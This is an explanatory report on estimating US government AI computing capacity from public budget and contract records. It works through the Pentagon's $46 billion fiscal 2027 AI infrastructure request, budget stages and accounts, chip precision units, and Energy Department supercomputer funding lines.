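# Estimating US Government AI Computing from Public Budgets and Contracts

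## Budget terms and computing units needed to read the record

The US government gets computing for artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways. The Energy Department has supercomputers at its national laboratories. The Defense Department buys its own equipment and rents capacity from cloud companies. Agencies of all kinds pay for AI software that runs on a supplier's machines. Budgets, appropriations laws and contract records show parts of this spending, but there is no official figure for how much AI computing the government has in total.

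The nearest thing to an official count of government AI computing is the inventory of AI "use cases" that agencies must keep. It counts the jobs for which an agency uses AI, so a chatbot that drafts letters is one use case, and so is a model that needs thousands of chips. Coverage is also incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed 23 agencies' compliance with their AI requirements, including the inventory, and found that ten had met them all. The Defense Department does not have to file an inventory, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, but the number of chips they used could have doubled or hardly increased.

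Dollars are not much easier to count. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, tried to trace five years of federal funding for AI research, and SCSP (2024) complained that nobody reports authorizations and appropriations in a standard, timely and accurate way. An estimator therefore has to infer the chips from scattered dollar figures, and can go wrong by treating a proposal as a purchase or by confusing one kind of computing speed with another.

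### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a Defense Department laboratory wants a $100 million computer in fiscal year 2028, which runs from 1 October 2027 to 30 September 2028. According to the timetable in the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025), planning starts in spring 2026, about 18 months before the fiscal year. The department sends its figures to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that September. The public first sees the number in February 2027, when the President submits the budget to Congress. The number is then a budget request, which gives the laboratory no money and which Congress may ignore. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure has the same legal standing.

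The next step is authorization, a law that permits a programme and recommends a funding level. The armed services committees draft one for defence every year. If Congress authorizes $120 million for the computer, that alone does not allow the laboratory to spend any money.

An appropriation creates budget authority, the legal power to commit money for a stated purpose. In a hypothetical example, Congress appropriates $100 million in January 2028. OMB then apportions the money, releasing it in portions, usually by quarter or by project. When the laboratory signs an order, its binding promise to pay is an obligation. When the Treasury pays the supplier, the payment is an outlay. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) describes these steps and the public documents that go with them.

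| Date | Event | Where a reader would find it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | President's request | Budget and the department's justification books | $100 million |
| October 2027 | Fiscal year opens under a stopgap law | Text of the stopgap | Nothing for the computer |
| December 2027 | Authorization | Funding tables of the defence authorization act | $120 million |
| January 2028 | Appropriation | The act and its explanatory statement | $100 million |
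| June 2028 | First order signed | USAspending.gov, the public database of awards | $60 million obligated |
| September 2028 | Fiscal year ends, first payment made | Quarterly execution report, for the whole account only | $60 million obligated, $10 million paid |
| March 2029 | Second order signed | USAspending.gov | $35 million more, $95 million in all |
| September 2030 | Last payment made; time for new orders runs out | Account totals | $95 million paid, $5 million unused |
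| September 2035 | Account closes | Account totals | $5 million cancelled |

Depending on the document, a reader could defend putting the computer's fiscal 2028 cost at $120 million, $100 million, $60 million or $10 million. Adding any two of these figures would count the same dollars twice. News reports could also cite a fifth, larger figure, the contract ceiling, which is the most that an agency may order under a contract.

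Budget records also become less detailed as money moves from request to obligation. The request may have a line item for this one computer. The quarterly execution reports and the budget's Appendix volume later show obligations only as totals for an entire account, which covers many programmes. The contract record is more specific, but somebody has to match it to the budget line by hand.

An enacted amount can also change later. An agency can generally move money between programmes within one account, which is called reprogramming, unless a statute forbids it. Moving money between accounts is called a transfer and needs explicit permission in law. According to the Congressional Research Service, some reprogrammings require notice to Congress, with thresholds that Congress sets. For example, the Department of Homeland Security in fiscal 2023 had to give 15 days' notice before increasing a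 programme by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever was less. Below such a threshold, an agency can raise or lower a computing budget line without a new law.

### Stopgaps and reconciliation money

The invented computer received no money in October 2027 because Congress had not finished its annual spending bills. Such delays are normal. According to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026), the Defense Department has worked under temporary funding laws, called continuing resolutions, in all but 12 of the last 49 fiscal years.

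A continuing resolution usually sets a rate instead of an amount. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), the funding available is a reference level, often last year's appropriation, multiplied by the fraction of the year that the resolution covers. The resolution in force in early December 2026 covers 1 October to 11 December, or 72 days. A programme that had $50 million last year would get 50 × 72/365, about $9.9 million. It may get less, because OMB uses the programme's usual seasonal pace of commitments if that is lower, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2021).

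Continuing resolutions affect computing more through their bans than through the funding rate they set. They bar "new starts", meaning activities that had no funding the year before. Since fiscal 2010 they have also barred the Defense Department from starting new production or raising production rates. Congress can add exceptions, called anomalies, and an agency can sometimes begin something new with money left over from earlier years. Otherwise, an agency has to wait to buy its first large AI cluster.

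It is less clear how much harm the waiting does. In 2021 GAO picked seven weapons programmes that had warned of delays or extra costs from continuing resolutions, and found that none had experienced either. The Marine Corps, for instance, wanted 56 amphibious vehicles after buying 30 the year before, so it ordered 30 under the resolution and 26 afterwards. Five years later GAO surveyed 74 programmes, of which 36 reported schedule effects and 33 reported little or no effect. Neither sample shows how common these problems are across all programmes. The department's obligation data for 2013 to 2023 show the effect on timing more clearly. In years when stopgaps lasted three months or less, research accounts had made about 41 percent of their obligations by the end of March, compared with about 31 percent in years with longer stopgaps. For procurement accounts, the shares were 34 and 24 percent.

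The House approved the current stopgap for fiscal 2027 on 1 September, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026). By 30 November Congress had still not finished the annual bills, and the administration had reportedly suggested another extension to 31 March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Democrats preferred February. Either date would make fiscal 2027 a long-stopgap year by GAO's definition, so low computing orders next spring would be weak evidence that anyone had dropped a plan.

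Everything so far concerns discretionary funding, which Congress provides through annual appropriations bills. Congress can also provide money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Pentagon documents call this money "mandatory", a term that elsewhere in the budget usually refers to benefit programmes such as Social Security. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding and $350 billion in mandatory funding. The Congressional Research Service lists AI among the priorities the Pentagon sought to fund with the mandatory money.

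Reconciliation money is harder to follow. The 2025 reconciliation law provided defence funds for broad purposes and specific weapons rather than for appropriations accounts, and it came without the usual committee statement tying each provision to a budget line. The money is also obligated more slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the share obligated at 50 percent almost a full year after passage, and notes that continuing resolutions do not extend such funds. The committee has a stake in the matter, since the armed services committees, not the appropriators, handle defence money in reconciliation. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, gave flexibility over when to obligate as one reason for requesting mandatory money, so the slow pace may be partly intended.

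### The account that pays

Defence appropriations come in accounts, each with its own purposes and its own time limit for new orders. Any of four can pay for some part of AI computing. (The Energy Department and the civilian agencies have different account structures.)

Operation and maintenance money is generally available for one year and covers day-to-day running costs. A cloud bill normally belongs here because the Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2008) classes equipment rental as an expense. Equipment purchases below a set limit belong here too. The regulation gives that limit as $250,000, but the Department of Defense's *Interim Guidance Regarding Increased Threshold for Determination of Expense and Investment Costs* (2023) reports that Congress raised it to $350,000. The limit applies to a complete system, and the regulation forbids splitting a purchase to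 get under it, so an office cannot properly use operating funds to assemble a $100 million cluster one server at a time.

Procurement money buys the larger equipment and is available for three years. Under the department's full-funding rule, the budget for the year of purchase must, with narrow exceptions, cover the whole estimated cost of a usable item, even if the supplier delivers over several years. That is why the invented computer had $100 million in fiscal 2028 and no budget line in 2029, although half the work was still to come.

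Research, development, test and evaluation money lasts two years and is the most flexible of the four. It can pay for scientific work and for leasing, maintaining and operating the facilities and equipment that support it, so a research line may include a purchased machine, a rented one or neither. Agencies can also fund development contracts in yearly instalments. A $100 million computer might then appear as three annual lines of about $33 million and look like three smaller purchases.

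Military construction money is available for five years and pays for buildings and the equipment built into them. Computers are movable, so they do not normally count as construction. The regulation also treats raised floors and utilities for movable equipment as part of the equipment's cost, provided that nobody alters the structure. Funding for one data centre can easily be split between two accounts, one for the building and one for the chips, in which case the construction line includes none of the computing hardware.

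Some defence organisations also run on working capital funds, which sell services to other parts of the department and cover their costs from the fees. If a computing service works this way, its customers pay for it out of their own appropriations, so adding the service's revenue to the customers' budgets would count the same money twice.

### Chips, speed and power

The basic physical unit is the accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has become a common reference for comparing them. Counting chips works well enough only when they are all the same model, because a newer accelerator may do several times the work of an older one.

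Computing speed is measured in operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop is 10^18. These figures mean little without the precision, the number of bits the chip uses to hold each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons have traditionally used 64 bits because they may run through millions of steps, and small rounding errors can build up until they spoil the answer. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. Developers commonly train them at 16 or 8 bits and may run them at 4, where a number can take only 16 different values. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, use less energy and fetch fewer bits from memory, so designers can fit far more low-precision arithmetic onto a chip.

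Nvidia's published peak speeds, rounded, show the size of the effect. They are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 64-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 1,980 | no such mode |
| B200 (the next generation) | 40 | 4,500 | 9,000 |

Suppose a government laboratory announces a 1-exaflop scientific supercomputer, rated at 64 bits, and a company announces a 10-exaflop AI cluster, rated at 8 bits. Both use H100s. The laboratory's machine needs 10^18 ÷ (67 × 10^12), or about 15,000 chips. The company's needs 10^19 ÷ (1,980 × 10^12), or about 5,050. The laboratory's machine has about three times as many chips despite its lower advertised speed, and would be rated at about 30 exaflops at 8 bits. With B200s rated at 4 bits, the company could advertise the same 10 exaflops using only about 1,100 chips.

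Converting a 64-bit rating into an 8-bit one requires knowing which chips a machine uses. The ratio of 8-bit to 64-bit speed is about 30 to 1 for the H100, more than 100 to 1 for the B200, and far lower for a supercomputer built from ordinary processors. The Top500 list, the best-known ranking of scientific supercomputers, uses the speed that a machine reaches on a standard 64-bit problem, while AI clusters are usually rated by their theoretical peak speed. Some vendors double that peak by assuming that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros.

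An H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity equal to one H100 at a stated precision. A machine's capacity in H100-equivalents is its speed divided by the H100's speed at the same precision. The choice of precision matters: a B200 equals 2.3 H100-equivalents at 8 bits but only 0.6 at 64 bits. For comparing AI capacity, 8 or 16 bits is the sensible basis. A scientific machine is then rated by what its chips could do on AI work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The unit leaves out memory and the network between chips, either of which can stall a large training run.

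Sometimes the only physical quantity made public is a site's electrical power. IT power is the power available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other overhead. If a site can draw 30 megawatts and overhead takes 6, the IT power is 24 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its share of IT power is higher because the processors, memory and network equipment around it also need electricity. Newer chips do more work per watt, so converting megawatts into computing capacity requires knowing the figure's date. It also requires knowing whether the figure describes equipment now running or the site's eventual limit.

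### Factories, owned machines, rented capacity and software

Headlines about government AI spending tend to combine four kinds of purchases, and spending $100 million on each would leave the government with very different amounts of computing.

Subsidies for chip factories, such as those under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, do not give the government any computing capacity. The manufacturer builds a plant and sells the output to its customers. The plant may not make accelerators, and if it does, the government has to buy them like any other customer.

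A government-owned computer adds capacity for as long as it stays in service. Budgets after the year of purchase include only its running costs, so a reader can learn little from a single year's budget about the machines already in service. Estimating owned computing requires adding up several years of purchases and subtracting the machines that agencies have retired.

Rented computing is a flow, and accelerator-hours are the natural unit for it. An agency that rents 1,000 accelerators for three months gets about 2.2 million accelerator-hours, as much as 250 accelerators running all year, but its access ends after those three months. The chips stay on the cloud company's books, so anyone comparing the government with private companies has to decide which of the two to count them under to avoid counting them twice.

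The link between spending and hardware is weakest for AI software and services. A chatbot subscription or an image analysis contract pays for engineers, support and the supplier's profit as well as computing, and the supplier seldom publishes the breakdown. The amount of computing also depends on use. An agency could hold licences for its whole staff and use very little computing, while one research team training a model on a rented cluster might use more than the whole staff. Contracts often combine software with rented capacity, and unless the order lists the two separately, the share of the price spent on computing could be anywhere from nothing to nearly all.

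## Reading a budget line: the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure

In April 2026 the Defense Department, which now publishes its budget as the Department of War, asked Congress for $46 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure". Press reports put the request at $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion or $46 billion. All three figures come from official budget documents, and knowing which document each came from explains the differences.

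Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* gave the smallest figure, $4.2 billion, and treated it as the cost of the whole programme. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal". A law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, gave the full $46 billion and a total of $58.5 billion that adds other AI spending and a project to connect the armed services' command networks.

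### Three lines that add up to $46 billion

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) covers the $350 billion that the Pentagon wants through reconciliation. At the end is a three-page table of individual budget lines. Three of its rows belong to the Sovereign AI programme:

| Account | Office | Budget line | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation and maintenance | Defense Information Systems Agency | 4GT9, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
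| Procurement | Defense Information Systems Agency | 21, Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure | $4.2 billion |
| Procurement | Office of the Secretary of Defense | 30, Major Equipment, OSD | $29.5 billion |
| Total | | | $46.0 billion |

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the department's networks and cloud services. The Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) is the Secretary's staff. The original table is in thousands of dollars, so $12.3 billion appears as 12,300,000. Earlier pages of the same document use millions.

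Only one of the three lines has "artificial intelligence" in its title. Defence Blog worked from the P-1, the Pentagon's summary of procurement lines. Searching the P-1's titles for AI infrastructure turns up the $4.2 billion in line 21 but misses the $29.5 billion under "Major Equipment". The P-1 does not include the $12.3 billion because operation and maintenance has its own summary. DefenseScoop's figure leaves out DISA because it came from the budget documents for the AI Arsenal, OSD's part of the programme.

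Programme names can also lead to double counting. In OSD's budget book, "AI Arsenal" refers to the $29.5 billion, but Greenberg Traurig uses "sovereign AI arsenal" for all $46 billion. Anyone who took the AI Arsenal and Sovereign AI for separate programmes could add them and get $75.5 billion.

Smaller mismatches often have a simple cause. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* puts the agency's operating request at $12.4 billion, while the Pentagon's table lists $12.3 billion. The table also lists a separate $85 million for repairs to DISA buildings. Adding that gives $12.385 billion, which rounds to $12.4 billion.

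Official totals can be wrong too. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit P-1* (2026) notes in a footnote that another budget volume understates the reconciliation request for Army missiles by $5.758 billion. The line-item table has a row of exactly that amount for THAAD missile defence interceptors, so the other volume probably left out that row.

### How line 30 can mislead

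Line 30 totals $30.5 billion in reconciliation funding, with $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal and $1 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund. The fund would invest in areas such as critical minerals, energy, manufacturing and AI hardware, but a stake in a hardware company would not give the government any computers to use. The fund's $1 billion is separate from the AI Arsenal money, although DefenseScoop reported that the AI Arsenal money would also set up the fund.

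The detailed justification is in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), in the volume for defence-wide procurement. The cost table for "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development" lists zero for fiscal 2027 because the cost tables cover only the regular, discretionary request. The $29.5 billion appears in a summary at the front of the volume and in the remarks below the cost table. A program that collected figures from the cost tables alone would record no funding for the AI Arsenal.

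Line 30 had $474 million in fiscal 2025 and $2.1 billion in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $30.7 billion, including $213 million of regular funding. Most of the earlier money went to a programme that helps companies, especially small ones, get new military technology into production. The AI Arsenal had no funding in 2025 or 2026, so the line's more than fourteenfold increase in 2027 is not the growth rate of an AI programme.

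The yearly figures also come from different stages of the budget process. The 2025 figure is labelled "actuals". The 2026 figure combines an enacted appropriation with a spending plan for money from the 2025 reconciliation law, and the 2027 figure is a request.

DISA's $4.2 billion line is also new, with no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog. The agency's operating line is much older, but it has funded the agency's ordinary work, so an estimator has no past spending on the programme to compare the request with. The Pentagon justifies the programme by saying that its offices have been buying separate clusters of GPUs as needs arose, and the cost of those clusters must be somewhere in other budget lines.

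The request is large relative to the accounts it would enter. Defence-wide procurement, which buys equipment for agencies outside the individual services, came to $7.9 billion in fiscal 2025 and $11.5 billion in 2026. The two AI procurement lines total $33.7 billion, about three times the 2026 figure. DISA's $12.3 billion in AI operating money is about twice the agency's entire regular request of $6.2 billion. Even if they received the full amount, both offices would have to place far larger orders than they usually do.

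### The drone request beside it

In the overview, the Pentagon groups the $46 billion with three other requests under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The group adds up to $102.5 billion, which a hurried reader might report as spending on AI. More than half of it, $53.6 billion, is for the "Drone Dominance" initiative:

| Part of the drone request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned vehicles | $16.9 billion |
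| Defence against hostile drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supply sites, containers and transport | $13.5 billion |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| Personnel, training and exercises | $4.3 billion |

Developing the software may take some computing, but the Pentagon does not list any computing purchases here. An account's name is also a weak guide to its contents. The drone line's whole $53.6 billion is in the research and development account, although it would pay for large numbers of finished vehicles.

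The other two requests in the group are $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for a set of AI projects that may include some computing.

### What the Pentagon plans to buy

The Pentagon would spend the $29.5 billion on hardened data centres at several sites and an "initial fleet" of GPUs and AI supercomputers to fill them. The buildings would be secure enough for highly classified intelligence work. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government as well as the military.

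The full $46 billion would also pay for regional computing centres in the United States and abroad. Some would support a central site for training models, and others would be near the headquarters that run military operations. The Pentagon also wants portable computers in containers for use in the field.

The overview includes investment in capacity that contractors would own and operate, although the word "sovereign" suggests that the government would own everything. Defence Blog read the word that way, and a budget passage quoted by Federal Budget IQ describes a "government-owned and operated AI ecosystem". The Pentagon does not give the size of the contractor-owned share, so an estimator cannot count the whole $46 billion as government-owned computing.

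The $12.3 billion in operating money is the hardest part to interpret. Its stated purpose, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, is to address "critical infrastructure capability gaps". Under the Pentagon's usual rules, operating funds cannot buy a computer system that costs more than $350,000. Unless a reconciliation law changed those rules, most of this money would probably go to services, rented capacity, power and facility work instead of government-owned clusters.

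The AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion apparently has to cover buildings as well as computers. The Pentagon's description of the program includes construction. The $350 billion reconciliation request has only $407 million for defence-wide military construction, all of it listed under homeland missile defence. The Pentagon gives no split between buildings and hardware. Hardware would get $11.8 billion if its share were 40 percent and $23.6 billion if it were 80 percent.

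The public descriptions also leave out the number and type of chips, the locations of the data centres, their electrical power and their opening dates. Any estimate of how many chips the money could buy therefore needs assumptions from outside the budget.

The budget documents give far more detail about other purchases than about AI. The line-item table lists 1,429 Patriot interceptors for the Army at $6.1 billion, or about $4.3 million each, but the quantity column is blank for the AI lines. OSD's procurement book even gives a quantity, an average price and planned contract dates for $5.3 million of radiation detection equipment. Security may explain some of the missing detail about the AI Arsenal, but the planning may also be at an early stage. The AI Arsenal's official title includes the words "Strategy Development", and the Pentagon has given it the code for items that are not yet ready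 for service.

### The request in Congress

The Pentagon asked for all $46 billion through reconciliation, which requires a separate law from the annual defence appropriations bill. Congress could therefore pass the appropriations bill in full without providing any of the money. The armed services committees would draft the defence part of the reconciliation bill. After House appropriators had drawn up their own bill, Federal Budget IQ noted that Congress did not yet have a reconciliation bill to consider. It warned that asking for the money outside the appropriations process greatly increased the risk that Congress would approve little or none of it.

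Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that by June 2026 Senate appropriators were playing down the chances of another defence reconciliation bill.

The same month, the House Appropriations Committee released its annual bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), as a subcommittee draft without bill or report numbers. According to Federal Budget IQ, the committee funded DISA's regular request in full. That request contains none of the Sovereign AI money, so funding it does not show that the committee approved the AI programme. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that House appropriators also added language requiring scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases. The language could affect where the Pentagon builds, but it provides no money for construction.

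*How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reported that by August, three of the four committees that handle the defence budget had finished their versions, leaving only the Senate Appropriations Committee. *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) reported that in late October, Congress still had to settle both annual defence funding and reconciliation.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated 15 November, after the midterm elections. According to a notice on its first page, it is a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The amounts in it are proposals, two or three steps from becoming law.

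The outlook for a reconciliation bill was poor by then. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Rogers thought any bill would have to be smaller and address the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. His committee would help write the bill, so his forecast is stronger evidence than an outside observer's. A smaller package could still include some AI money.

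The annual defence authorization act, whose Senate version for fiscal 2027 is S. 4784, would not provide the $46 billion. In early December 2026, that money was still only a request.

### Whether the Senate moved any of the AI money

The Senate draft did rescue part of the reconciliation request. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, the committee moved nearly $69 billion of it into annual funding. The largest amounts that the committee describes went to weapons:

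| Programme | Requested through reconciliation | Moved or added in the Senate draft |
|---|---|---|
| New multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion |
| F-35 fighter | $13.0 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | $3.0 billion |

Not every item in the table received all the money requested. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported the Golden Dome figure as a deep cut, although the committee's stated concern was that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme. The drone initiative received about 6 percent of its request.

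The four amounts total $58.7 billion, which leaves about $10 billion of the $69 billion. Some of the remainder probably went to other munitions that the Pentagon had also placed in its reconciliation request. Even if the committee had put the whole remainder into AI infrastructure, it would cover less than a quarter of the $46 billion.

The bill's procurement totals provide a separate check. Of the draft's $285.6 billion for procurement, $61.3 billion goes to the Army, $113.4 billion to the Navy and $78.9 billion to the Air Force, leaving $32 billion for all other buyers. The two AI procurement lines total $33.7 billion, so the draft cannot contain both in full.

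Neither calculation rules out a smaller amount. Any AI money moved from the reconciliation request should appear in the committee's detailed funding tables as an increase over the regular request, in line 21 or 30 of defence-wide procurement or in DISA's operating line.

The committee had little room for the programme in any case. Its total of $1.0727 trillion is within $26 million of the President's regular request for the same activities, so it had to pay for the $69 billion by spending less elsewhere. It did this partly by funding several warships in instalments. An extra $46 billion for AI would have required much larger cuts or a higher total.

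### One-time money and the appropriators' objections

One-time money arguably suits data centres, because much of their cost comes at the start, for buildings and chips. Reconciliation money would also avoid the stopgap laws' ban on new starts and give the Pentagon more freedom over when to place orders. Greenberg Traurig calls the $46 billion a "multi-year" investment, so the Pentagon may not intend to commit all of it in fiscal 2027.

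The Senate Appropriations Committee replied that one-time money should add to adequate annual budgets, not replace them. It complained that the Pentagon had split its request this way for a second straight year. Its main example was munitions, for which the Pentagon wanted to use one-time money to start multiyear contracts. The committee called this "at best, a contradiction in terms" and said companies will not invest in new factories unless they can count on steady orders.

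That argument is weaker for AI chips than for missiles. A missile maker may have no large customer except the US military and its allies, but chip suppliers sell mainly to private companies and would have reason to expand even without regular Pentagon orders.

The committee's concern about stable funding applies more strongly to running the data centres, which would need electricity, staff and repairs every year, and new chips as the old ones aged. OSD's published plan for line 30 ranges from $135 million to $438 million a year between 2028 and 2031. It lists nothing for the AI Arsenal and doesn't show who would pay to keep it running. The Pentagon may still have a plan for this, since the same table leaves out the reconciliation money even for 2027.

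The committee also noted that the Pentagon had obligated only 50 percent of its money from the 2025 reconciliation law after almost a year. The law's deadline may explain some of the delay, because the Pentagon has until September 2029 to place orders and so has less reason to hurry than it would with a one-year deadline. The committee said this pace was slower than for ordinary appropriations but gave no comparable percentage for them. GAO's figures for procurement and research cannot supply one, because they measure the share of a year's orders placed by March rather than the share of available money obligated.

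The 50 percent figure still helps estimate timing. If Congress passed the full $46 billion in March 2027 and the Pentagon committed it at the same pace, the Pentagon would have signed orders for about $23 billion by early 2028. Working computers would come later, after suppliers had delivered the chips and builders had finished the data centres. A new construction programme could also move more slowly than the mix of purchases in the 2025 law.

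### A checklist for any budget line

The same six checks work for any budget line that might contain AI computing. Here we apply them to the $500 million request for "AI Pace Setting Projects", which is in the same group as the $46 billion request.

| Check | Question | Answer for the $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Which account would pay, and what may it buy? | Research and development, which can buy computers, rent them or do neither |
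| Agency | Which office would spend the money? | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Type of funding | Is it annual money or reconciliation money? | Reconciliation |
| Stage | Is it a request, authorization, appropriation, obligation or outlay? | Request |
| History | Did the same activity have money before, perhaps under another name? | The 2027 table has no earlier years, so the reader must look up the line's number, 0604133D8Z, and title, "Alpha-1 Development Activities", in older budgets |
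| Description | What would the money buy, and how much of it? | Tools to automate the department's work, plus "infrastructure, data, models, policies, and talent", with no quantities or split |

The word "infrastructure" means some of the money could go to computing, but the description doesn't specify how much. An estimator should enter this line as a range from zero to $500 million and keep it separate from money Congress has already provided.

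## Energy Department supercomputers: matching budget lines to machines

The Pentagon's AI request has large budget lines but no named machines, whereas the Energy Department's national laboratories announce each new supercomputer by name, usually with the type of chip. The department's budget rarely gives a machine its own line, though, so an estimator has to work out which line pays for each machine and how much of that line goes to other things.

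Most of the civilian money goes through Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), a programme of the department's Office of Science. Congress provided $1.036 billion for it in fiscal 2025 and $1.116 billion in 2026, and the President requested $1.104 billion for 2027. The programme's budget justification, the Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, gives this split, in millions of dollars:

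| Activity | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 310.0 | 332.6 | 322.6 |
| Berkeley computing centre | 146.5 | 154.3 | 151.0 |
| Argonne computing centre | 215.2 | 238.0 | 225.0 |
| Oak Ridge computing centre | 260.0 | 275.0 | 265.0 |
| Planned data facility | 8.0 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Network between laboratories | 93.5 | 97.3 | 103.0 |
| Software linking the facilities | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
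| Total | 1,036.2 | 1,116.3 | 1,104.4 |

Most of the research money goes to scientists and software, with some for test machines and quantum computing centres. The three centres that house the large computers would get $641 million in 2027, or 58 percent of the programme's budget.

Budget headings can make a cut at one of those centres look like growth in computing. The request reduces the Berkeley centre's funding by $3.3 million, but the heading that includes it, "High Performance Production Computing", rises by $12.7 million because it also covers the planned data facility, which gets $16 million more.

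New machines have no row of their own because the department includes those payments in the centres' budgets, along with staff, electricity and maintenance. The justification's capital equipment table shows only $5 million a year and no major items. Anyone relying on that table alone would miss two large computers that are about to enter delivery.

Electricity accounts for little of the centres' spending. Frontier and Aurora, the main machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne, drew about 63 megawatts between them in benchmark tests. At that rate all year, they would use about 550,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $33 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. The request for the two centres is $490 million. The remaining $457 million is a loose upper limit on what they could spend on machines in 2027, since it also has to cover staff, maintenance and storage.

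### Tracing a machine through its project code

Budgets usually list a future machine under the code of the project that will deliver it. OLCF-6, at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, will deliver Discovery. NERSC-10, at Berkeley's National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, will deliver Doudna. ALCF-4, an upgrade at Argonne, has no machine name in the 2027 budget. Anyone looking for past payments on Frontier would search older budgets for OLCF-5.

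The justification also shows roughly how far each project has progressed. Large Energy Department projects go through numbered "critical decisions", and at CD-2 the department fixes the cost, scope and schedule. Doudna and Discovery both have CD-2 baselines, so the department has a total cost for each, although the annual justification omits it. Both projects enter their delivery phase in fiscal 2027.

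A machine is easy to miss in a single year's budget because its payments run over several years. Frontier cost about $600 million, more than twice Oak Ridge's budget line for 2026. Spread over five years, that would be $120 million a year, which could be mistaken for ordinary operating costs. Oak Ridge's line stays between $260 million and $275 million from 2025 to 2027, even though delivery of Discovery begins in 2027. Payments for Discovery may be replacing payments for Frontier, but the published figures are not detailed enough to check.

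Leases make the purchase even harder to identify in the budget. The department lists "system leases" among the Berkeley centre's operating costs and uses the same phrase in the joint entry for Argonne and Oak Ridge, so a leased computer may never appear as equipment. Oak Ridge's separate entry lists "maintenance" instead of "system leases", which could mean that the laboratory currently has no lease or could just be less careful wording.

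### The machines and who pays for them

The table covers the department's three exascale machines, which each exceed one exaflop at 64 bits, then Berkeley's current machine and the newer systems.

| Machine and laboratory | Status | Price | Accelerators | Power | Delivery | Funding line | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | Operating | About $600 million | About 37,700 AMD MI250X | 25 MW | 2021 | ASCR, Oak Ridge | Department, unless leased |
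| Aurora, Argonne | Operating | About $500 million | About 63,700 Intel Max | 39 MW | 2023 | ASCR, Argonne | Department, unless leased |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | Operating | About $600 million | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | 30 MW | 2024 | Nuclear weapons computing | Department |
| Perlmutter, Berkeley | Operating | About $146 million | About 7,200 Nvidia A100 | 3 MW | 2021 | ASCR, Berkeley | Department, unless leased |
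| Doudna, Berkeley | Under construction | – | Nvidia, number unknown | – | From fiscal 2027 | ASCR, NERSC-10 | Department, unless leased |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Under construction | Part of $1 billion with Lux | AMD, number unknown | – | 2028 | ASCR, OLCF-6 | Department, unless leased |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Announced | Part of $1 billion with Discovery | AMD MI355X, number unknown | – | Planned for early 2026 | AI and Quantum office (request) | Unclear |
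| Equinox, Argonne | Under construction | – | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | – | Planned for 2026 | AI and Quantum office (request) | Unclear |
| Solstice, Argonne | Announced | – | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | – | No date | AI and Quantum office (request) | Unclear |

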